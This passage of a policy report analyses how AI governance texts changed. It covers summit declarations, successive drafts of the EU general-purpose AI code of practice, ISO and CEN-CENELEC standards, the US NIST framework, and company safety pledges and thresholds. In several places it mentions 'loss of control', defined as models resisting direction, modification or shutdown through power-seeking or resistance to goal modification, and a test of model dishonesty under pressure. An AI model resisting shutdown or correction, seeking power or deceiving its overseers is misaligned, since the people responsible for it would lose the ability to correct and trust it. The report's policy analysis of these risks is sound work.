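Some observers welcomed the shift away from extreme risk. Tasioulas and colleagues thought the Paris summit was a missed opportunity overall, but they were glad it moved away from "AI safety" rhetoric about existential threats. They preferred the Paris text's attention to sustainability, human rights, inclusivity and the future of work. eTrade for all, a partnership that promotes digital trade in developing countries, called the summit a success that had rebalanced the debate about risk. People who rank present harms as highly as extreme ones saw the shift as a correction to an agenda that a few rich countries had set at Bletchley.

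The summits' membership widened along with their agenda. Bletchley had 28 countries and a cap of about 100 guests, while New Delhi had three times as many countries. Most of the newcomers have no frontier developer, but they have an interest in computing power, training and systems that work in their languages. The New Delhi declaration covers access and skills at length. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes a shift from safety as the organising idea towards the spread of AI and its use in development. States that have never had a say in AI governance might reasonably consider that shift an improvement.

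This defence works much better for Paris than for New Delhi. Three of the four values that Tasioulas and colleagues praised in the Paris text were missing from the New Delhi text a year later, and the fourth, the future of work, remained mainly as training and reskilling. If the organisers had replaced extreme risks with present harms, the present harms should still be there. The New Delhi text keeps the benefits that nearly every government wants and drops both kinds of risk.

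Another defence is that safety work moved elsewhere. At Paris, CSIS found lively discussion of frontier risks, including loss of human control, at some of the roughly 100 side events, and the first full International AI Safety Report came out shortly before the summit. The RUSI commentary, though scathing about Paris, advised against trying to steer India back to the Bletchley agenda. It argued that combining extreme risk, development and social harms would produce weak results on all of them, and recommended separate channels for a few capable states to work on security. Small groups of governments issued their own statements in September and November 2026.

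If the work had been moved by design, we would expect a text assigning it to another body. The Paris statement could have referred the threshold proposals to the safety institutes in one sentence, and the early draft, which included monitoring and mentioned the network, came close to doing so. The final version refers to a planned UN dialogue and scientific panel on AI but assigns the thresholds to neither. It is hard to see this as a first step, with governments agreeing on a little now and returning for the rest later. Seoul had built on Bletchley in that way, but the next two summits went backwards.

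Moving the work to smaller groups also changes who can ask for it. Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were among the 27 countries behind the Seoul promise, which would have given them a place in discussing how dangerous a model must be before someone has to act. A group limited to states with the most advanced AI and the institutes to test it would exclude them.

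## Or are rights dropped first? The drafts of the EU code of practice

The first draft of the EU code of practice, from November 2024, required developers to treat large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, alongside the extreme risks of CBRN weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control. The final text of July 2025 still makes the extreme risks compulsory but lets each developer decide whether its model poses a systemic risk of discrimination. The Paris statement, which dropped its language on extreme risk, came out between these two versions, so the political mood of those months can't explain both changes.

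### What the code does and who wrote it

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the "provider" (in practice the developer) of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The code's safety and security chapter sets out how to do this. Following the code isn't conclusive proof of compliance, but *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that took part in the drafting, calls it the "default and straightforward means" of showing compliance.

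The independent chairs who drafted the code wanted broad agreement on its structure and principles, but they did not have to win a vote, and no company, government or campaign group could block a passage. They received 427 submissions before they started, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). They also met national governments and members of the European Parliament.

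In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs also included notes explaining most of the changes since the first draft, and they attributed several to company objections. Summit hosts publish no comparable notes. The chairs' notes still need checking against the drafts, because the chairs had an interest in making each change look reasonable.

### The list of risks, version by version

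In this table, "compulsory" means that every provider had to treat the risk as systemic. "Optional" means that the provider decided whether its model posed the risk, though some versions required it to consider the question.

| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
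| Cyber offence | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Loss of control | Compulsory | Compulsory, as "loss of human oversight" | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Manipulation | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Automated AI research | Compulsory | Part of loss of human oversight | No separate entry | Part of loss of control |
| Large-scale discrimination | Compulsory | Compulsory | Optional | Optional |
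| Privacy | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Environment | Optional | Optional | Absent | Optional |

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) described the discrimination risk in one line, as large-scale illegal discrimination against individuals, communities or societies. The second draft kept this description, added examples such as the widespread use of a model in high-stakes automated decisions, and excluded intentional misuse. Three months later the chairs moved discrimination to the optional list.

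The final version, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), is more complicated than either label suggests, because a risk can enter a provider's assessment in two ways. Four risks enter automatically. For everything else, the provider lists the risks its model could pose, drawing on examples that include risks to non-discrimination, privacy and the environment. It then analyses their nature and sources and decides which are systemic.

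A provider must therefore consider whether its model poses a systemic risk of discrimination, but the provider decides the answer. If it decides the risk is systemic, it must take the same steps as for nerve agents, including risk scenarios, model evaluations and a decision on whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Otherwise, it doesn't have to take any of those steps. The final text thus keeps discrimination in the lower position the third draft gave it, and leaves providers to decide whether it needs full assessment.

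The final text gives rights more weight than the third draft in some respects. It names fundamental rights as one of five types of risk that providers must consider. It restores the environment, which the third draft had left out altogether, and lists child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images among its examples. In the first draft, the chairs had only asked how the list should treat those images. The protests of March 2025 may have helped, but they did not get discrimination back on the compulsory list.

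Rights had also been given less weight in a less visible part of the second draft. The AI Act defines a serious incident by four kinds of harm, one of which is a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The chairs asked signatories to concentrate on incidents that were "more feasible to identify", and their examples covered the other three kinds. This is understandable, since a death is easier to notice than a pattern of unfair decisions, but it again directs attention to harms that people can already count.

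### Loss of control, and AI that does AI research

At Bletchley, negotiators had replaced a passage about AI systems seeking influence with "unintended issues of control". The code's chairs renamed loss of control "loss of human oversight" in the second draft but, unlike the Bletchley negotiators, later restored the original term. The final definition covers "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and mentions power-seeking and resistance to goal modification as possible causes.

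The automation of AI research did lose its own entry. The first draft listed it as a separate compulsory risk because it could greatly speed up AI development, with unpredictable results. The second draft listed it only as an example of how people might lose oversight. The final text refers to models "autonomously creating or improving" other AI systems as a possible cause of loss of control, and includes the ability to automate AI research among the sources of risk that providers take into account.

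The chairs' note on the second draft suggests why. They had clarified that a model's capabilities "are not risks in themselves", and automating research is a capability. But the merger narrows what a provider has to assess. Suppose a company's models make its research five times faster, but its staff can still correct or shut down any model. The first draft would have counted that speed as a systemic risk. Under the final text, the company could judge its risk of losing control acceptable, and would have to analyse the speed separately only if it chose to identify it as a further risk.

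The loss was small under this report's definition of highest-stakes risks, which includes automated research only if it leads to loss of control or mass-casualty misuse. It was greater for people who think a sudden acceleration is dangerous in itself, for example because regulators could not keep up.

### Outside testing and publication

Two other requirements changed in every version. They depend on two documents: a framework that sets out the company's general approach to managing risk, and a report on each model.

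| Version | Testing by outsiders before release | What the provider publishes |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | "Sufficient independent expert testing" | Framework and model reports, with redactions |
| Second draft | Needed only if the provider can't show that the model adds no risk beyond those on the market, or lacks the expertise to test it | Framework and model reports, or similar documents |
| Third draft | Needed unless the model counts as sufficiently safe | Information the public needs, where publication is necessary to assess and reduce systemic risks |
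| Final | Needed unless the model is similar to one already treated as safe, or the provider can't find a qualified evaluator | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks |

The chairs recorded why they had weakened the requirement for outside testing in the second draft. Providers had complained that there were few qualified assessors, that the work could be unnecessary and onerous, and that the requirement might become a system of official approval before release. Other participants had asked for stricter testing than in the first draft. The chairs limited the requirement to certain cases and let a provider use its own staff if it found no suitable assessor. In the third draft, they made outside assessment the default again.

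The exemption for similar models is narrower than it sounds. According to Samwald and colleagues, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, and no known difference between the two may materially increase the risk. A model that advances the frontier would normally fail this test. The exemption is more generous about older reference models. A model released before July 2025 can serve as the reference without having gone through the code's assessment if the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

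The requirement to publish model reports got weaker with each new draft. Providers said that it was too burdensome and went beyond the Act. The chairs replied in the second draft that they had eased it by allowing companies to redact sensitive commercial information, but the first draft already allowed this in almost the same words. The real change was that companies could publish a model card or system card instead, which most of them already did. The third draft required publication only where necessary.

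The changes to testing also made the demotion of discrimination more serious. Outside assessors look only at the risks the provider has identified, so they have no duty to examine one the provider wrongly left out. 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) pointed to a similar effect on transparency, where a provider could refuse to give companies that build on its model any information about an optional risk it had not selected.

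### The case for the demotion, and the case against

The first of the chairs' two reasons was the legal definition. In a statement published with the final text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they wrote that the definition centres on risks "specific to capabilities that match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. An old and fairly weak model can rank job applicants unfairly, so on this view discrimination is a problem of AI in general. The same reading led them to draft for only 5 to 15 providers, although they warned that hundreds of models might pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years.

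They also reasoned that other laws suit these risks better. The third draft named the AI Act's own chapters on AI systems, the EU's data protection law (the GDPR) and its laws on digital services and digital markets. This division of labour is sensible. Whether a hiring tool discriminates depends partly on the employer's data and how managers use the scores, which the model's developer can't see. But the knowledge needed to make a nerve agent is in the model itself, whoever deploys it.

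The digital-rights group CDT made the most detailed reply. It had complained about the first draft too, when discrimination was still compulsory. CDT (2024) thought that the list favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over rights risks for which there was already evidence. After the demotion, CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argued that the other laws leave large gaps:

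- The AI Act's duties on AI systems depend on how risky the system is, so a frontier model inside a low-risk product may bring no duty to protect rights.
- The maker of a high-risk system must manage only the risks that it can reasonably reduce through its own design or by giving users information. It usually can't redesign the model underneath.
- The law on digital services requires rights assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
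- The law on digital markets contains no such assessment at all, and how the GDPR applies to AI models depends on the individual case.

The point about high-risk systems is the most important, but it is a little overstated. The maker of a hiring tool can't retrain the model, but it can test the tool's output, correct the scores or buy a different model. It needs information from the developer to do this well, and CDT noted that the code required developers to share only limited information about their training data with downstream companies.

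Some of the legislators who negotiated the AI Act for the European Parliament also objected. The joint civil-society letter cites an MLex report of 25 March 2025 on their "great concern". They argued that a code meant to apply the law should not narrow what the legislators had agreed, and like CDT, they relied on Recital 110. A recital is part of the preamble to an EU law and helps courts interpret the articles, but can't override them.

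### What the law supports

Article 3(65) of the Act sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the developer to the companies and people who use the model.

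The chairs relied on the first condition and their critics mostly on the second. Since a systemic risk has to meet all three conditions, the chairs were right that a serious threat to rights doesn't automatically count as one. CDT objected that asking whether each risk is specific to advanced capabilities adds an extra layer of conditions, but the Act already includes that condition. But the legislators named fundamental rights in the definition, so they must have thought that some risks to rights could meet it.

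Recital 110 supports the critics' case more. It lists dangers that international approaches have identified, and it names "harmful bias and discrimination" in the same sentence as CBRN weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and problems of control. (Its phrase for the last of these, "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", also appears in the Bletchley Declaration, so a softened summit phrase became part of the preamble to a binding law.) The chairs cited this recital as a basis for their four compulsory risks, which cover most of the dangers in that sentence but not discrimination.

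They could answer that the recital lists subjects that deserve attention, while the article decides which of them count. That works only if they applied the article's test evenly, and their treatment of manipulation suggests that they didn't. Weak models can already produce large numbers of false news stories, so on a strict reading manipulation isn't specific to advanced models either. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, responded to the third draft in *EU AI Act* (2025), which found no convincing evidence that the performance of the best models played a major role in online misinformation.

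The chairs dealt with this by rewriting the entry. In the first draft, it included general disinformation and loss of trust in the media. The second draft limited manipulation to risks "specific to high-impact capabilities", and the final text stresses personalised persuasion over several turns of conversation. The chairs could have tried the same with discrimination. CDT cited research finding that larger models were better at processing African-American English but could also be more biased against its speakers. An entry limited to biases that grow with a model's capabilities could reasonably have been included on the list.

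That research doesn't prove CDT's whole case, because a bias that gets worse as models improve may still exist in weaker ones. The final code lists being specific to advanced capabilities as an "essential" feature of a systemic risk, and growing with capability as a "contributing" one. The Act doesn't define "specific". Karathanasis, in *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, finds other ambiguities in the Act's definition of systemic risk, such as its use of both "high-impact" and "significant impact", and asks whether providers will exploit them.

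So the law allowed the demotion but did not require it. A provider must still assess any systemic risk that its model poses, whether or not the code names it. If the EU's courts read "specific" broadly, a provider that dismissed discrimination as a risk could have followed the code's steps and still have broken the law. To prevent that reading, the chairs suggested in their final statement that the Commission issue enforcement priorities limiting the duties to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

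### Who signed, and what signing involves now

By 30 July 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic had committed to signing the code and Meta had refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. Meta said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

xAI accepted the chapter with the rules on weapons and loss of control but rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright, so the rules on extreme risks were evidently not what it objected to. This fits with companies' own safety frameworks, which already suggested that promising to assess catastrophic risks required little of the leading developers that they weren't already doing.

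Under the chapter, a signatory must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market, give the AI Office its unredacted framework within five business days of adopting it, and review that framework at least once a year. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines. Officials can check whether a provider has assessed the four compulsory risks and whether the assessment is rigorous, but if a provider leaves out discrimination, they first have to decide whether its reasons were good enough.

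Outsiders are in a worse position because the rules on publication are weak. A company that studied discrimination carefully and found no systemic risk may publish much the same summary as one that dismissed it in a line. Researchers can still compare the frameworks that companies do publish. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares eight companies against the code's rule on identifying risks and names frameworks for five of them. Meta is one of the five, so the code is being used to assess even a company that refused to sign it.

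The list may also have shaped what companies write. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an example framework for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the third draft. The framework's summary of unacceptable risks begins with the four compulsory ones. METR was writing about catastrophic risks and had no reason to add discrimination, but a company that copies the example will start with the same four risks.

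### What changed without a veto

The best test of the chairs' independence is how they responded to companies' on-the-record objections. Providers opposed compulsory outside testing, and the chairs weakened the requirement but restored it as the normal rule in the next draft. With a veto, the providers could have kept the weaker version. They did better on publication, where the chairs reduced the requirements with each draft. The chairs may have found the objections to publication more persuasive, or they may have conceded on publication to win on testing.

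Hugging Face went further and asked the chairs to make three of the four compulsory risks optional, all except cyber offence. It argued that nobody could yet show due diligence on the other three by an agreed scientific method, and that only large companies could afford to try. The chairs refused. But the code could succeed without Hugging Face's signature, so the refusal does not show how the chairs would have responded to the same demand from OpenAI and Google.

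The groups that wanted discrimination restored had less leverage than either. A developer can threaten not to sign the code, which a rights group or a member of the European Parliament cannot do, and this would push drafters towards the companies even if they read every comment equally. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, judged the third draft's safeguards "considerably diluted from the first draft". But in their notes on the second draft, the chairs did not say that any company had objected to including discrimination, and they gave a legal reason for demoting it. The company pressure that civil society suspected is therefore plausible but unproven.

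It is also hard to tell how much of the outcome came from the missing veto and how much from the drafters' own convictions. Anne Bouverot called catastrophic risks "science fiction" while running the Paris summit, and they were dropped from its statement. Hugging Face described the code's version of loss of control as "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than to a plausible hazard, but it stayed in the code. One of the code's chairs was Yoshua Bengio, who has warned about loss of control for years and also leads the International AI Safety Report. Another was Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament known for her work on digital rights, so the group that demoted rights included someone who cared about them.

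The chairs recommended that the Commission review the chapter about every two years, which would put the first review in mid-2027. The next drafters could then put discrimination back on the compulsory list without any change to the Act. They could remove loss of control the same way if they agree with Hugging Face.

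## Are risk limits left out, or left to companies? Technical standards and company pledges

The EU code lets each developer decide whether its model poses a systemic risk of discrimination. Technical standards and company pledges usually leave each organisation to decide the more basic question of how much risk is too much.

### A frontier developer gets certified

A company can hire an accredited auditor to certify that it complies with ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard published in December 2023. A frontier developer seeking certification first chooses what the certificate will cover, which could be the chatbot it sells but not the models it is still training. It then writes an AI policy, sets criteria for acceptable risk, assesses its risks against those criteria, and chooses controls. The standard lists 38 controls in an annex, and the developer may leave one out if it gives a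 reason.

The standard also requires the developer to assess how its systems could affect individuals and society, but the developer decides what to conclude from that assessment. One developer might refuse to release a model that raises a novice's chance of making a nerve agent by a tenth of a percentage point, while another accepts an increase of 20 points. Both can pass the audit, because the auditor checks that the criteria exist, that staff applied them and that the company kept records. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) says the standard governs whether an organisation has a policy or a procedure, "not what a model does when tested".

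So nobody has to ask which test result would stop a release, whether anyone outside the company has tried to extract a weapons recipe from the model, or whether the company should train a more powerful model at all. The certificate still has some value, since a company that ignores its own limit risks losing its certification. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. Its safety policy already set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but a competitor without such thresholds could have earned the same certificate.

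ISO/IEC 23894, on managing AI risk, requires even less. It is guidance, so no auditor can certify a company against it. The listing for the European edition, CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024), says any organisation can adapt it to its own context. It applies a general standard, ISO 31000, which defines risk as the effect of uncertainty "on objectives", and each organisation chooses its own objectives. The newer ISO/IEC 42005 covers effects on individuals and society over a system's whole life. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) considers ISO/IEC 42005 closer in spirit to the EU's concern for fundamental rights, but that standard is also guidance.

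### Why a process passes more easily than a number

An international standard goes through several stages, and a numerical limit would have to stay in the text through all of them. The examples come from ETUC's February 2026 newsletter.

| Stage | What national bodies decide | What it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Whether to start | Two-thirds of voting committee members, plus enough experts | Checking that an AI system functions correctly |
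| Committee draft | Whether the text is ready for a wider vote | Consensus in the committee | Schemes for assessing AI systems |
| Enquiry | Whether the full membership accepts the draft | Two-thirds of active members in favour, at most a quarter of all votes against | "AI-enhanced nudging", then about to enter this stage |
| Approval | Yes or no to the final text | The same shares | Final ballots are sometimes unnecessary, if the enquiry leads to no technical changes |

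A clause directing companies to set their own risk limit will rarely lose votes at any of these stages, because each company expects to choose a limit it can accept. If the clause instead sets the limit at one in a million, every delegation has something to object to, and those that find the limit too strict can join those that find it too lax in voting against it.

The breadth of the standards also makes risk limits hard to set. ISO/IEC 42001 applies to a hospital that uses AI to read scans as well as to a company that trains frontier models, and no single limit would suit both. *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (Gornet, 2025), a doctoral thesis based partly on interviews with JTC 21 experts, concludes that standards bodies keep their texts general to avoid hard choices about values. In Gornet's view, the resulting standards repeat the ethical principles they were meant to make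 precise. Gornet recommends writing standards for particular uses, which would allow specific requirements.

This explanation differs slightly from the view that parties agree only to what the least willing of them accepts. If the drafters already know that a standard for everyone can't contain a risk limit, no government has to refuse one.

### What the European Commission asked for

European harmonised standards looked more likely to contain limits, because they support a binding law. The European Commission's current request for them, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), replaced one from 2023. It asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline of 31 August 2025, which was ten weeks after the request.

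The request was stricter than ISO practice in several ways. The standards had to address risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and where possible they had to include "objectively verifiable criteria" for checking compliance. CEN and CENELEC could use international standards only if those were compatible with the Act's purpose. This limited their options because most existing ISO and IEC work protects the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, according to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC).

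But the Commission's request left some decisions to providers. It asked for standards that require providers to "select, declare, and reliably measure" their own accuracy metrics and levels. Standards could define levels for particular kinds of system "where justified". The JRC also accepted that standards might be unable to prescribe accuracy thresholds for every high-risk system. It wanted standards to specify how a provider should choose its thresholds and what evidence the provider needs.

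Part of the draft on risk management is available as CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). It corrects the main fault that Europeans had found in ISO/IEC 42001 by addressing risks to people, and it states that it is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". It has clauses on how a provider should set criteria for acceptable risk, both for individual risks and for all the remaining risks together, but the scope clause says that the document "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

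That wording probably came from ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, rather than from a dispute about AI. The scope clause of ISO 14971 has a nearly identical sentence about manufacturers. JTC 21's draft also takes some of its definitions from that standard and describes its approach as based on product safety. The drafters seem to have adopted delegation to companies along with the rest of the template, which fits the view that omissions follow from who drafts a standard and what they start from.

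### Acceptable harm to a fundamental right

JTC 21 did argue about acceptable risk, and the hardest part was fundamental rights. The problem began with the Commission's original proposal for the Act, which required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" and to judge the remaining risk acceptable. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) called this test unworkable, especially on a narrow reading. The final Act requires reduction only as far as is "technically feasible", but the remaining risk must still be "judged to be acceptable". The phrase doesn't specify who judges, but in practice the provider does, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) pointed out.

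According to ETUC, by September 2024 JTC 21 had decided not to develop its risk standard with ISO and IEC and had set up a group on risk acceptability. A public appeal for help, StandICT.eu's *Managing the safety, health and fundamental right risks of AI systems*, explains why the group's job was difficult. Engineers have many methods for deciding how much risk to health and safety is acceptable, but few for rights. The appeal's example is an AI system that decides who may enrol on a course. A student it wrongly rejects may lose the right to education, and benefits to other people typically can't make up for that.

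Suppose the system handles 10,000 applications and wrongly rejects 2 per cent of them. An engineer can report that 200 students lost their places, and perhaps reduce the number to 100. Under a standard with a 1 per cent limit, those 100 wrongful rejections would be acceptable. Rights groups might well prefer a standard without a number to one that appears to permit violations. Companies might prefer it because they keep their freedom. Both sides could then support the same omission for opposite reasons, much as Sunstein's judges agree on a result without agreeing on why.

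The draft of May 2026 deals with the subject in an annex on fundamental rights, which includes a part on setting criteria for "interferences" with them. The annex is informative, so it gives advice but adds no requirements. The Ada Lovelace Institute had predicted in 2023 that neither the Act nor its standards were likely to settle such questions. If the Commission recognises the standard in this form, a provider that follows it will be presumed to comply with the Act on the basis of limits the provider set for itself.

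This argument is stronger for delegating decisions about rights than for delegating decisions about weapons. A limit on how much a model may help someone make a nerve agent doesn't permit anyone to violate a right, and rights groups would have no reason to oppose it.

### A failed vote and a late law

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up standards development by handing six late drafts to a small group and allowing JTC 21 to skip the final vote on any draft that passed its enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that when the vote was skipped, the committee would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version. An objector who failed to defeat a draft would therefore have to wait until the second edition for the objection to be addressed. The law firm CMS noted that several committee members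 had warned that the changes could undermine consensus.

The shortcut was first tested on prEN 18286, the draft on quality management, which failed its enquiry in January 2026. A European draft needs support from enough national bodies and from countries with enough of the population, and ETUC reported that prEN 18286 fell short on both. The draft also drew 1,288 comments, and members met in London for five days in March to go through the disputed ones. The revised text then went to a formal vote, which closed on 11 June, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication in July and described it as the first in support of the Act. Digital Policy Alert dates its recognition in the EU's Official Journal to 14 October.

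Together, the objectors therefore had enough votes to force another round, but they delayed the standard by only a few months, and what they won in return is confidential.

The other main standards are further behind. The table combines ETUC's February newsletter with later listings, including *AI Risk Management* (2026) from DIN, the German standards body, and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* and *prEN 18282* (2026).

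| Standard | Subject | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | In the Official Journal since 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | At enquiry; German consultation closed on 11 November 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Sent to enquiry in May 2026; publication listed for 30 May 2027 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | In February 2026, about to go to the Commission before enquiry |
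| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Still a draft in July 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Due at the Commission by 15 June 2026, before enquiry |
| prEN 18284 | Data quality | As for bias |
| prEN ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging | Enquiry due to close on 10 February 2026 |

CEN and CENELEC had wanted these standards available by the last quarter of 2026. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, three months before the listed publication date for the standard on human oversight, so the Commission may have to extend it. ISO/IEC 42001 was also being adopted as a European standard, but ETUC stressed that nobody intends to harmonise it under the Act.

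The catalogue of AI risks that JTC 21 removed from its main risk standard seems to have survived as a "Check List for AI Risks Management". Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists it among the documents under development. It is due to be a technical report, which informs readers but can't impose requirements.

The slow drafting also delayed the law. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that in November 2025 the Commission proposed starting the duties for high-risk systems only when standards and other support were available. The final amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), attributes part of the unexpectedly heavy compliance burden to late standards. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, 16 months later than planned, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices,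 a year later than planned. Companies that wanted more time therefore benefited from the committee's disagreements, whether or not they caused any of them.

### No European standard for frontier models

None of these European standards covers the most serious risks from frontier models. The Commission's request concerns high-risk systems, which the Act defines mainly by their use, and the JRC confirms that the request excludes the duties on general-purpose models. The standards therefore cover a hospital system that contains a frontier model, but not the same model giving advice on nerve agents through a public chatbot. This gap comes from the scope of the request, and the code of practice covers it for now.

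The Commission could also request standards for general-purpose models. MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission has delayed doing so to test the code first. The delay seems reasonable because tests for these models go out of date quickly and JTC 21 has taken a long time over better-understood subjects. Waiting also keeps the rules on loss of control away from a committee that would have to reach consensus on them.

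Members of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC have approved a project on large language models, ISO/IEC 26200. According to ETUC, it will define testing methods, performance criteria, ways to reduce bias and "risk management protocols" for fields such as healthcare, finance and education. ETUC's description does not include weapons or loss of control. They could be added under risk management or security, but only if an expert proposes them and the working group agrees.

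### Deletion by order

In the United States, by contrast, the government openly ordered deletions from a risk framework. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 after wide consultation. Like the ISO standards, it leaves limits to the user, and it states that it "does not prescribe risk tolerance". *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* criticises both the framework and the ISO standards for describing what an organisation does but revealing little about how its systems behave.

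In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan directed NIST to revise the framework and "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". One obvious target was a passage prioritizing diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce that manages AI risks. The instruction could also affect the framework's 2024 companion on generative AI, which lists twelve risks, including "information integrity", harmful bias and environmental impacts, as well as help with CBRN weapons. In February 2026 ETUC was still referring its readers to the 2024 document.

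NIST had already changed another text, its agreement for researchers working with the US AI Safety Institute. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that the new version no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness", and instead gave priority to reducing "ideological bias". The deletion is well documented because the magazine could compare the new agreement with the old one.

Motives are much easier to establish from an order like this than from a summit draft, because the order has a date, an author and a list of topics to delete, and nobody has to infer who objected. The list names social and environmental subjects but not weapons or loss of control. The same Action Plan told the government to evaluate frontier models for national-security risks, including cyber-attacks and CBRN weapons. In this respect the American deletions are closer to the EU code, which weakened its coverage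 of rights but kept extreme risks, than to the Paris declaration.

### Three company pledges

Pledges involve fewer parties than standards and have no formal stages, so companies could in principle agree on stronger wording. In July 2023, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight promises to the White House. Another nine had joined by July 2024. In May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and the total later rose to twenty. The New Delhi pledge followed in February 2026.

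| Item | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | None | Each company sets its own | None |
| Outside testing | Internal and external testing for dangers such as biological misuse and self-replication | Companies consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" | None; better tests in under-represented languages |
| Promise not to deploy | None | Applies if a company can't keep risks below its thresholds | None |

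The Seoul pledge contains the most contentious item in any of these texts, a promise by companies "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" in the extreme case. The promise depends on thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable", and here too the wording doesn't specify who decides. Companies were to take advice from trusted parties, including their home governments "as appropriate", but each wrote its own thresholds. Sixteen rivals with very different estimates of the danger would probably not have signed if they couldn't set their own thresholds.

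The White House companies had earlier promised external testing, but the Seoul pledge only required companies to consider the results of such testing and explain how outsiders took part, "if at all". Keeping the strongest promise in the Seoul pledge may have required concessions elsewhere, although the texts alone can't prove that such a trade took place.

The New Delhi pledge doesn't mention thresholds, but it left the Seoul pledge on them in place. The host had chosen other subjects. Global Government Forum gives the title of the first commitment as "Advancing Understanding of Real-World AI Usage", and ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026) reports that the findings are meant to inform policy on issues such as jobs. These aims are useful but require little of the companies. To build on Seoul, the host could also have invited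 them to report on their thresholds.

### What companies wrote when they set their own limits

The thresholds that companies wrote differed widely. xAI's framework of August 2025 was unusually precise. For biological and chemical misuse, models had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests. For loss of control, they had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure.

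Meta's February 2025 framework based its thresholds on outcomes instead of test scores. Under it, Meta would stop development if a model could uniquely enable a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack that the company couldn't prevent with safeguards. The framework had no threshold for loss of control. Both companies' frameworks could satisfy the Seoul wording, but nobody can tell from them which company would stop first.

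Several companies also made their promises conditional on competitors:

- **Google DeepMind** stated in February 2025 that its adoption of the measures in its framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.
- **OpenAI** gave itself the right in April 2025 to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. The same revision removed persuasion from the risks that the framework tracks.
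- **Anthropic** went furthest in February 2026. It had promised since 2023 not to train or release models above certain capability levels unless adequate safeguards were ready. It dropped that unilateral promise, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* magazine that such commitments made little sense while competitors pressed ahead. The company still undertook to delay development in some circumstances, for instance if it led the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant.

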